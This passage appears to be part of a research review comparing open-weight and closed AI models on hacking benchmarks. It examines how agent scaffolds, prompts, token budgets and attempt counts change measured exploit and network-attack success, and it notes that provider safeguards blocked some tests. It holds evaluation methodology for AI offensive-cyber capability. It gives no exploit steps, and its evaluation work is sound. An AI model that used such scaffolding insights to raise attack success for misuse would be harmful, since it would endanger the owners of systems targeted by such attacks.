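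The rows differ in more than the scaffold. In the tests by Li and colleagues, an agent could submit several candidate inputs and learn from the result of each. One of their untrained starting models made multiple submissions on a quarter of the tasks they examined, and more than ten on a tenth of them. Tencent Xuanwu Lab withheld all feedback from the patched version. Tencent also changed the conditions between its two runs. It blocked web searches for GLM-5.2, but for GLM-5.1 it only checked the logs for them afterwards. Tencent calls the 0.8-point improvement "modest but meaningful", but the difference is about 12 tasks, which is well within chance.

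High CyberGym scores are also weak evidence of how well a model handles the rest of an attack. Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview score almost the same on CyberGym. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, reports that on ExploitBench Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 16 to 18 of 41 bugs and Kimi K3 on none. The set-ups differed, but probably not by enough to explain this gap. GLM-5.2 in Atuin scores above Mythos Preview on CyberGym, though it got only half as far in AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones".

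The four results from Fireworks AI come from one tester, but on a harder task, because the agent also had to patch the flaw. Patching lowered V4-Pro's score only slightly, since it completed the patch in 94.7% of the cases where it had produced a valid crash. Opus 4.8's low score of 5.9% clearly reflects how rarely it produced anything to validate. It reached the first validation step on only 70 of the 697 tasks and solved about 41 of those (59%), while V4-Pro reached that step on 678 tasks and solved about 374 (55%). The 70 tasks Opus reached may have been easier than average.

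Fireworks could not complete the tests on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 because the providers' safeguards blocked them. Its results can help customers see which models will do security work on an ordinary account, but they are poor evidence of the models' skill. If safeguards also interrupted some GPT-5.5 runs, V4-Pro's 6-point lead over that model partly reflects those interruptions. Fireworks sells hosting for Kimi K3 and V4-Pro, the two models that came out ahead.

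Sites that collect these scores seldom correct for any of this. LLM Stats ranks seven models on CyberGym, and all seven results are self-reported.

### Changing only the model

Keeping the scaffold fixed and changing only the model gives a better comparison. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini did this with eight models at Hacktron, a firm that sells AI security testing. The models looked for 15 bugs in Fider, an open-source web application for collecting user feedback. Fider's maintainers had patched these bugs after the models' stated training cutoffs. The agents had no internet access and could only read the code and write test scripts. The firm also ran two of the closed models in their developers' own scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code.

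| Model | Scaffold | Weighted score | Bugs found (of 15) | Critical and high-severity bugs (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Hacktron | 89% | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | Hacktron | 77% | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (closed) | Hacktron | 77% | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 (open) | Hacktron | 69% | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Hacktron | 60% | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Codex | 49% | 7 | 4 |
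| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Hacktron | 46% | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 (open) | Hacktron | 46% | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Claude Code | 43% | 5 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 (open) | Hacktron | 20% | 3 | 2 |

The weighted scores fit a scheme that gives 5 points for a critical bug, 3 for a high-severity one and 1 for a medium one, out of 35. A single critical bug is then worth 14 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's 20-point lead over DeepSeek V4 is the equivalent of one more critical bug and two more medium ones. Hacktron reports one result per model, so a second run could easily change the order.

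DeepSeek V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 20 points when both run in Hacktron's scaffold, but leads by 20 when GPT-5.5 runs in Codex instead. The same change of scaffold that gave GPT-5.5 40 points gave Opus 4.8 only 3, an example of the interaction between model and scaffold described earlier. Hacktron suspects that Opus's safeguards held it back, or that its own reasoning led it to dismiss real findings.

The test measures how well each model finds flaws by reading a small web application's code inside one company's scaffold. It does not test attacks on a running system, and its scores don't count false alarms. Pedhapati and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 6 months behind but don't explain how they derived that figure from the number of bugs found. Hacktron has a stake in the outcome because it makes the scaffold that did best and has a partnership with OpenAI, whose model came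 first.

Another security firm's test had a similar result. Tarun Koyalwar of ProjectDiscovery examined how closed and open models behave when they attack websites. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* (2026) reports that leading open-weight models did nearly as well as closed ones under identical conditions. However, Koyalwar argues in *Watching Agents Work* that a solve rate reveals almost nothing about what a model can do or where it fails.

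The security company Irregular uses private tests, which greatly reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers. Its Atomic Tasks each test a single skill, such as breaking a cipher, and Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that it designs them to avoid overlap with public challenges. CyScenarioBench consists of attacks with many stages, and FrontierCyber of open-ended research on real targets. Irregular hosted both open-weight models itself:

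- GLM-5.2 solved three Atomic Tasks and nothing in the other two suites. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) judges its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its reliability lower.
- Kimi K3 solved several Atomic Tasks and became the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge. It solved nothing in FrontierCyber, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says that the best closed models still have a clear advantage on the hardest tests.

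Closed models first solved CyScenarioBench challenges in early 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. If "early" means January to March, the lag is four to six months, close to AISI's estimate. A first solve is an unreliable measure, though, because it depends on how many attempts the tester makes. A model that solves a challenge in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in twenty. Irregular doesn't publish scores, attempt counts or token budgets for either model.

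This makes some of Irregular's comparisons hard to interpret. Irregular says GPT-5.2 had better end-to-end results on CyScenarioBench than GLM-5.2. But it also says that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% at the end of 2025, and its *Model Evaluation* found that the related GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of the suite. GPT-5.2 may have got further without finishing, or Irregular may have retested it later with a better set-up. Irregular's business is testing advanced models, so it has a commercial reason as well as a scientific one to keep its suites private.

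### Two open-weight models against one closed model

Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, examined what an attacker could achieve by using two open-weight models together. In each of ten penetration-testing scenarios, a model had to find and exploit a vulnerability by itself. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.1 overall but succeeded in different scenarios. When Lebovic took the better result for each scenario, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7.

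The pair had two attempts at every scenario and twice as many tokens as Opus 4.7 (10 million against 5 million at the lower budget, and 50 million against 25 million at the higher). A second attempt helps even when the same model makes both. The test would need a comparison with two runs of GLM-5.1 to show that the benefit comes from combining different models. It would need either two runs of Opus 4.7 or Opus paired with another closed model to compare open-weight and closed models at equal attempts.

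Lebovic defends the doubled budget by comparing costs. One full run through the scenarios cost $3.57 with V4-Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7, so an attacker could run V4-Pro 36 times for the price of one Opus run. This argument is reasonable for measuring what an attacker can get for a fixed sum. Taking the best result is also realistic, because an attacker usually knows which attempt got in. But the result doesn't mean that either open-weight model is as capable as Opus 4.7. Unlike most of the other comparisons here, Lebovic's post doesn't advertise a product.

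### AISLE's small models and the missing search

Security firms often argue that the system around a model matters more than the model. The claim became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview* argues that defenders should have access to such models before similarly capable models become widely available. If cheap open-weight models can already find the same bugs, restricting access achieves much less.

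Stanislav Fort is the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, on two bugs that Anthropic had publicized. He gave each model only the function containing the bug, in a single request without tools. All eight found the bug in FreeBSD's file-sharing code. Only gpt-oss-120b fully explained the subtler one, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's network code, though Kimi K2 explained part of it. Fort concluded that the competitive advantage comes from the system built around the model, not from the model itself.

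Critics replied that isolating the function removes most of the work. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. The prompt for the OpenBSD bug also hinted at the answer by telling the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is where the flaw lies. Fort lists both points among his caveats and calls the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He expects a good system to isolate the relevant code itself.

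Another objection concerns false alarms. After a reader's complaint, Fort also gave the models the patched FreeBSD function. Six models examined both versions three times each. They reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. For the other five, the perfect detection score partly reflects a tendency to call any suspicious code vulnerable. In a real search of a program with 10,000 functions and one serious bug, a model that wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless functions would still produce about 100 false alarms.

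Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) made models do part of the search by giving them the whole file containing each of two bugs, with a simple instruction to find the vulnerability. Semgrep tested five models and ran each one eight times. No model fully identified either bug. On the FreeBSD file, Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting a different problem. When Semgrep supplied just the faulty function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep counts as open, did so in six. Narrowing the search therefore helped both closed and open models.

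Eight runs are too few to show that these models can't find the bugs. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs would still fail all eight about two-thirds of the time. Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview, so its test doesn't show how far ahead that model was. Semgrep also sells code analysis, so it could benefit from its main practical advice, which is to use conventional code analysis to pick out suspicious places before asking a model.

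Later attempts suggest that a system can do at least some of the narrowing. AISLE built one that rediscovered the FreeBSD bug with cheap models, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, but it did not claim the same for the OpenBSD bug. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a workflow that reviews code in chunks. With it, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug in all three runs, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 failed all three times in the same workflow, so the result also depended on the model.

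Niels Provos ran an openly available workflow on the flawed OpenBSD code, which he had committed himself in 1998. According to APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a small Qwen model could not run the workflow, so he used GLM-5.1 on Z.ai's servers. To confirm the OpenBSD bug, however, he used Opus 4.6 with some manual steering. His work is encouraging for open workflows, but it does not cleanly test an open-weight model.

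Firms can find support for either open-weight or closed models by choosing which models and scaffolds to compare. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested how well models find one type of flaw, in which an application hands over a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. The share of known flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds, one of which was Semgrep's own product, and Semgrep concludes that the scaffold matters more than the model. The open-weight GLM-5.2 found 16.0% of the flaws and the closed Mythos 13.9%, but Mythos ran only inside Anthropic's security product, which also looked for many other types of flaw, and Semgrep graded its results by a different method. Among models given the standard prompt, the best closed one, Claude Opus 5, found 38.2%, and the best open-weight one,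 Kimi K3, found 24.4%.

On CyberGym, by contrast, changing GLM-5.1's scaffold from Claude Code to Atuin added 15 points, while Z.ai's own results within Claude Code rose by 45 points over three models. According to noze, those results were 23.5% for GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1. Most of that increase probably comes from the models, though some may come from improvements to Claude Code. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the security firm Winfunc is removing parts of its scaffold because newer models no longer need such detailed instructions.

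One small experiment suggests that open-weight models gain more from a good system than closed models do. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo tested models on variants of a single old bug. Most open-weight models did much worse than Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, but a purpose-built scaffold closed most of the gap.

That experiment covers finding a flaw, and the advantage may not extend to using several flaws together. According to a Cloudflare report quoted by the newsletter writer ndurner, other leading models running in the same scaffold as Mythos Preview found interesting bugs and described them well, but stopped before linking them into a working attack. Irregular describes a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which often completed the early stages of an attack but failed to carry its progress through the rest.

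## Experiments that swap the agent scaffold

Running one model on the same tasks in several scaffolds is the most direct way to measure a scaffold's effect. Doing this with both open-weight and closed models would show how much the gap between them depends on the scaffold. Researchers have published many scaffold swaps, but most use only closed models, and the larger ones test coding or office-style work. There is less evidence on hacking, and it often comes from teams testing a scaffold they built themselves.

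### What each type of scaffold does

The ReAct loop leaves most of the work to the model. Other scaffolds take over some of it.

A planner-executor scaffold separates strategy from action. In Starace's version, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then starts afresh with only the plan and carries it out. Scaffolds with several cooperating agents divide the work further. In *D-CIPHER* (2025), a planner delegates tasks to executors, which report back with a summary. This can keep the planner's history short, since the planner doesn't need the output of every command.

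A basic scaffold runs a command and returns the output once the command has finished. That works for a file search but not for a debugger, which an analyst uses to pause a program and inspect it step by step. EnIGMA, a hacking scaffold from 2024, added interactive commands that keep a debugger or a server connection open between the model's turns. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a training environment with the same commands, and cautions that models may not use them regularly.

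Some scaffolds also replace the early part of a long history with a summary. Others cut that part off, as the Cybench agent did.

Khurana and Jain (2025), in *SoK*, rate security agents from 1 to 5 on six abilities, including planning, memory, tool use and reflection. An agent at the lowest level of reflection, for instance, never checks its own work. The table uses similar categories to match scaffolds with the weaknesses they could reasonably be expected to make up for, but these matches are not measured effects.

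| Scaffold feature | Weakness it could make up for | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | Acting without considering the last result | Leaves planning and note-taking to the model |
| Planner and executor | Getting lost in details without a strategy | A bad plan misleads the executor |
| Cooperating agents | Losing sight of the goal or missing mistakes | Details get lost between agents |
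| Interactive tools | Clumsy use of debuggers and servers | The model may ignore them |
| Summaries of old context | Forgetting earlier findings | A summary can omit the vital detail |
| High-level commands | Getting the syntax of individual commands wrong | They cover only actions the designers foresaw |

As with the malformed commands discussed earlier, a feature would narrow the gap only if the open-weight model had more of the matching weakness.

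### The GAIA experiment

GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace ran five closed models on 139 of these questions, three times each, in three scaffolds: ReAct, planner-then-executor, and a team of a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The table gives the difference in points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs that a software fault spoiled.

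| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold failed on the harder questions, but it held among the Claude models on the easier ones. Starace also compared two statistical models of the results. In one, changing the scaffold shifts every AI model's odds of success by the same factor, and in the other the factor can differ between AI models. The second fitted far better (p < 0.0001), which is good evidence that the effect of changing the scaffold depends on the AI model.

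The scaffold affects the two models differently enough to change which one leads. Starace's figures imply that, on the harder questions, GPT-5.5 led Opus by about 20 points in ReAct (76% to 56%) but trailed it by about 6 in the three-agent team (78% to 84%). If the spoiled runs count as failures, Opus trails in both scaffolds, by about 20 points in ReAct and roughly 9 in the team.

The team structure itself may not have caused Opus's improvement. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the team and planner-then-executor scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Those two scaffolds had identical tools, and they multiplied Opus's odds of success by similar factors compared with ReAct (about 3.3 for the team and 3.6 for planner-then-executor). Opus may have benefited from the different tools, from having a plan, or from both. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning,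 so the planning step may have replaced reasoning they would normally do themselves.

More structure did not always help the weaker models. On the easier questions, Haiku scored lowest with the planner-then-executor scaffold, at 22.6%, about 23 points below its best scaffold when spoiled runs count as failures. An evaluator who gives an open-weight model an elaborate scaffold to help it could therefore lower its score.

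### Coding, terminal and web tasks

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects published results for the same model in different scaffolds. Its largest set comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent completes tasks at a command line, much as a hacking agent does. Among 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median difference between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points, and the difference was at least 10 points for 14 of the models.

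| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex CLI) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) |

Different teams submitted these leaderboard entries, so prompts, software versions and budgets may differ as well as the scaffold. The difference between the best and worst scores also tends to grow with the number of scaffolds tried. The survey's figures are therefore better evidence that scaffolds matter than of how much a typical change of scaffold affects scores.

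The survey also allows a few comparisons of open-weight and closed models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 70.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, both in mini-SWE-agent, a gap of 6.8 points. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Opus 4.5. Comparing that score with DeepSeek's 70.0% would give a gap of 10.9 points, which is 60% larger for the same two models.

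Mismatched scaffolds can also favour the open-weight model. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 74.3% in a specialised scaffold called WebTactix. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2% in BrowserGym, a scaffold shared by many models, and 71.6% in a specialised scaffold of its own. DeepSeek's lead is 23 points when Gemini uses BrowserGym but less than 3 when both models use specialised scaffolds.

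Even when two scaffolds produce similar totals, they may solve different tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds running GPT-4o on 300 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues and the five together solved 184, but every scaffold solved only 52 of the same issues. Part of this variation is chance, since five runs in a single scaffold would also together solve more issues than one run. Still, testing a model in a single scaffold probably misses tasks that it could solve in another.

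The choice of model also matters. Bandel and colleagues tested each of five models with each of five scaffolds on six benchmarks. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the choice of model explained more of the variation among closed models than the scaffold did. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the scaffold matters more than the model when models of similar strength attempt long tasks. Both can be right, because the model's share of the variation depends on how much the chosen models differ. The best open-weight model and a closed model released a few months earlier are similar in strength, so the scaffold is likely to matter a good deal when comparing them.

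### Hacking scaffolds in 2024

Early hacking experiments had mixed results. In Cybench's comparison, the added tools helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could explain these differences.

High scores on InterCode-CTF, a collection of 100 high-school-level challenges, do not seem to require interactive tools. EnIGMA, which has such tools, had seemed to make a stronger case for them by solving 72 tasks, compared with 40 for the benchmark's original agent. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) then reported solving 81 of 85 tasks (95%) without any. The agent, built at the nonprofit Palisade Research, was a ReAct loop with a planning step. Without the planning step, it still solved 78 tasks, and a more complicated design that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better.

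The plain agent and EnIGMA were tested under different conditions. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, mostly because they relied on web resources that no longer worked. If all 72 of EnIGMA's successes were among the remaining 85 tasks, its success rate on those tasks would be 85%, so the choice of tasks could account for up to 13 of the 23 percentage points between the two agents. The plain agent also had five attempts at each task and used a more powerful model, o1-preview, to write its plans.

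The comparison with the simpler loop that Turtayev and colleagues started from is more convincing. With that loop, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten, and it did worse than the older GPT-4. A test using only that loop would have badly underestimated GPT-4o, and correcting this didn't require an elaborate scaffold. The experiment doesn't show whether interactive tools help with harder reverse-engineering tasks, where a debugger is more useful.

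### Attacks on whole networks

For longer attacks, scaffolds have made a much bigger difference. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (*Incalmo*, 2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and tested Claude Sonnet 4 on them in two scaffolds. One was a command shell with a prompt the team wrote with an expert. The other, Incalmo, let the model choose high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and used prewritten code to carry them out. The model could also consult Incalmo's record of the network and possible routes through it.

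Sonnet 4 obtained at least one important asset in 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo and in 3 with the shell. It had five trials per network, and one success was enough for a network to count. Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks with Incalmo and on none with the shell, so the lenient scoring doesn't explain the difference.

Further tests on smaller sets of networks showed which parts of Incalmo mattered:

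- Without the high-level tasks, none of the ten models tested succeeded in any of ten networks.
- Without access to the records, models succeeded in one to five fewer networks out of ten.
- When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to carry out every task itself instead of relying on the prewritten code, it failed in all three networks tested.

Much of the skill therefore came from Incalmo's code. Incalmo also made the models look more alike, as each of the ten models succeeded in 6 to 9 of ten networks. The small Claude Haiku 3.5 stole far more data from one network with Incalmo than Sonnet 4 did with the shell. Tests with Incalmo can show what an attacker could achieve with a given model, but they are a poor way to rank the models.

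All ten models were closed. Singer and colleagues also tried two open-weight models, DeepSeek and Llama 3, but report that they failed to follow instructions and could not run shell commands correctly. They give no results for either model with Incalmo. Those results would have been useful because Incalmo would have spared the models from writing shell commands. An evaluator who tested them with the shell alone would have concluded that they had almost no ability to attack a network, but with Incalmo they might have come close to the closed models or failed for other reasons.

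Newer models depend less on this kind of help. In one attempt with only a shell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped without scanning the target network. In later tests by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed one simulated network attack with only a shell in two of five trials. But without the Incalmo toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks.

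Success on simulated networks also doesn't guarantee success on real ones. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested six scaffolds, including Incalmo, Codex and Claude Code, on a real network. The study's own scaffold, ARTEMIS, which has a supervisor and sub-agents, clearly did best. The others mostly reported flaws that a routine scan would find. ARTEMIS could keep working for more than 10 hours while the others stopped earlier, so its advantage comes from both a better structure and more working time.

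The scaffold also affected refusals, which occurred with two of the other scaffolds, Claude Code and MAPTA, but not with ARTEMIS running the same underlying models. Using the same scaffold for every model could therefore understate a closed model's skill by triggering its safeguards more often, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. All the models named in the study are closed.

### Tests with both open-weight and closed models

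An experiment to test whether the hacking gap depends on the scaffold would need to run several open-weight and closed models in each of several scaffolds. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues come fairly close in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025). They work at Alias Robotics, which develops the CAI scaffold and a model called alias1. They ran several models on Cybench in CAI, then held 20-minute contests in which two teams of agents attacked each other's machines while defending their own. In the contests, each model used a different scaffold.

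| Model | Cybench score in CAI | Share of contest points, with scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 31% | 69.6% (CAI) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 46% | 42.6% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5 or GPT-5-Codex (closed) | 28% | 42.6% (Codex) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 18% | 22.9% (Gemini CLI) |
| A Qwen3 model (open) | 10% | 13.6% (Qwen Code) |

Qwen came last in both tests, and the order of the other outside models barely changed. But alias1 rose from second place when every model used CAI to first when it was the only model using it. CAI may have given alias1 an advantage, but the contest was also a different kind of task and covered only two easy machines.

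Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also claim that alias1 in CAI scored 2.6 times as much as the next best agent. That figure compares alias1's best results from four matches with each opponent's result from one. The average shares in the table are a fairer guide, and alias1's is about 1.6 times the next best.

Hacktron compared scaffolds using only closed models, and Iozzo's result, which favoured open-weight models, came from variants of one bug. In coding, the choice of scaffold affected Kimi K2 Thinking slightly more than GPT-5. These results suggest that a better scaffold could narrow the hacking gap, but they are too few and too varied to show by how much. They give little sign that it would reverse a large lead.

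### Whether models do best in their own scaffolds

Developers can train a model on the tool names and command formats of their own scaffold, and the model may then do worse in a scaffold that uses different ones. This would make a comparison unfair even if every model ran in the same scaffold.

On Terminal-Bench, models did not usually do best in their developers' scaffolds. GPT-5 did best in OpenAI's Codex CLI, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worst in Anthropic's Claude Code and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst in Google's Gemini CLI. In Hacktron's bug-finding test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored lower in their developers' scaffolds than in Hacktron's. Evidently, a scaffold's other features can outweigh any benefit a model gets from a familiar format.

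Some evidence points the other way. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic and Google report scores for their own models that are 2 to 4 points higher than the best results in open scaffolds. The survey attributes this difference to the developers' scaffolds, but it lists extra computation and selecting the best candidate answer among those scaffolds' likely advantages, so familiar tool formats may explain little or none of the difference.

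*Claw-Eval* checked whether its common tool format suited Claude models better than others. The format rejected only 3.3% of tool calls across 14 models, and four models from other developers had fewer rejections than Claude Opus 4.6. Badly formed calls are therefore unlikely to have distorted its results much. The check can't detect subtler problems, such as a model that writes valid calls but picks the wrong tool because the names are unfamiliar. To measure those, a tester would have to change only the names and formats of the tools.

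The bias could help or hurt open-weight models. Z.ai tests its GLM models in Claude Code, and if it also trains them there, they may be as well adapted to that scaffold as Claude is. A model whose developer never used Claude Code might be at a disadvantage. Published scores don't distinguish between these cases.

### Whether simple scaffolds are now enough

Some developers argue that newer models need little more than a basic loop, and several results support them. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% in the much larger OpenHands. On GAIA's easier questions, Claude Opus 4.7 did best in the simple ReAct scaffold. Winfunc's decision to trim its scaffold, mentioned earlier, is also consistent with this view.

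The choice of scaffold still seems to matter on harder and longer tasks. Opus 4.7 did far better on GAIA's harder questions without the ReAct scaffold, although the tools also differed, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gain. On Terminal-Bench, the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each varied by more than 13 points between scaffolds. Sonnet 4.5 still needed help on most of Anthropic's simulated networks. A simple scaffold is probably enough for a strong model on a short challenge, but testing with one can substantially underestimate what the same model can do in a long attack.

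Closed and open-weight models may stop needing a scaffold at different times, which would affect the measured gap. If a closed model has just become able to attack a network with only a shell, and an open-weight model of Sonnet 4's ability has not, a test with the shell would show a large gap. The gap might be small in a test with Incalmo, since models of very different strength succeeded with it on most networks. A well-funded attacker would choose the scaffold that works, so the shell test would overstate the protection that the lag provides.

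## Experiments that vary tools, prompts and hosting

Changing the scaffold alters many things at once. Other experiments keep the agent loop fixed and change one setting, such as the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the model's replies. Still others run the same open-weight model through different hosts.

### The joint testing exercise

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran the broadest hacking experiment of this kind. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI, the EU's AI Office and an Australian team tested two open-weight models, called Model E and Model F. The full report dates from January 2026, but the Network released results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), so the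 models are at least that old.

The teams used the 40 Cybench challenges and 79 from InterCode-CTF. In the baseline, each model had ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running shell commands and Python. The teams then varied the prompt, the tools, the token limit and the temperature (a setting for randomness) one at a time, and studied how results changed with the number of attempts. The exercise shows how sensitive hacking scores are to these choices, but it does not measure the gap between open-weight and closed models because both models are open-weight.

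Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results together. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, and higher temperatures significantly lowered only Model E's scores. These results are more reassuring about average scores than about the gap between models. The preferred statistical model lets the effect of temperature differ between E and F, but not the effect of prompts, so it can't detect whether a prompt helps one model more than the other.

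### How the prompt changed the lead

The teams compared the baseline prompt with two more structured ones. One included an instruction to use chain-of-thought reasoning, and the other added step-by-step instructions and a worked example. All three prompts were run at a temperature of 1.0. The table shows average success rates on InterCode.

| Prompt | Model E | Model F | E's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
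| Baseline | 67.5% | 56.5% | 11.0 |
| Chain of thought | 62.0% | 55.6% | 6.4 |
| Step by step, with an example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 12.0 |

Both structured prompts lowered both models' scores. The chain-of-thought prompt lowered E's score by 5.5 points and F's by only 0.9, while the prompt with an example lowered E's by 4.7 and F's by 5.7. As a result, E's lead was 6.4 points with the chain-of-thought prompt and nearly twice that, 12.0 points, with the example prompt. Seah and colleagues' own averages therefore don't support their statement that E keeps a lead of 10–11% with the structured prompts.

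Some of the change in the lead may be chance. The report gives standard deviations between attempts of 4.5 points for E with the chain-of-thought prompt and 5.5 for F with the worked example. If each model varied as much with the other structured prompt, the standard error of the change in the lead, over ten attempts, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.5^2 + 4.5^2 + 5.5^2 + 5.5^2}{10}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

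The lead changed by 5.6 points, less than twice the standard error. This is a good reason to test a gap with several prompts, but not a reliable estimate of how much prompts matter. On Cybench, where both models solved about a tenth of the tasks or fewer, E's lead was 2.3 points with the baseline prompt and also with the worked example.

### Running out of tokens and giving up

When the teams doubled the token limit on Cybench from 2.5 million to 5 million, Model E solved almost no additional tasks, even though it had reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed runs. Model F had reached that limit in 19% of its failed runs.

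Judging by the transcripts, extra tokens mostly gave E more time to repeat itself. In 55% of its runs, consecutive reasoning steps were nearly identical at some point, and in 29% it issued the same command at least three times in a row. F was more prone to giving up. The scaffold included a tool for this, and F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs with the baseline prompt, whereas E abandoned fewer than 10%. Removing the tool might have raised F's score or only lengthened its failed runs, but the teams didn't try it.

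To estimate the effect of smaller budgets, Seah and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it solved the task within a given number of tokens. By this measure, both models made most of their gains before 1 million tokens. The finding may not apply to stronger models, which can make use of much larger budgets. The teams also have no 5-million-token results for F on Cybench.

### Why extra attempts soon stopped helping

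The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. This is what one would expect, because repeating a task reduces only part of the uncertainty. With $N$ tasks and $k$ attempts at each, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/k}{N}$$

Here $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for the model, and $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much its results vary when it repeats the same task. More attempts reduce only the second term. If a model solves 57% of attempts on 79 tasks and the two terms are equal for a single attempt, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points with one attempt per task, 4.3 with five and 4.1 with ten. Even unlimited attempts would leave it at 3.9, so an evaluator with money for more runs would do better to add tasks. When two models attempt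 the same tasks, some of the variation in difficulty cancels out of the comparison, so extra attempts help a little more than these figures suggest.

Results on the same task often varied between attempts. On InterCode, F solved 45 of the 79 tasks (57%) in some attempts but not in others, and E did the same on 39 (49%). Both models would therefore score much higher on pass@10 than on average success rate.

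### Temperature and its hidden partners

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token $i$ a number $z_i$, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

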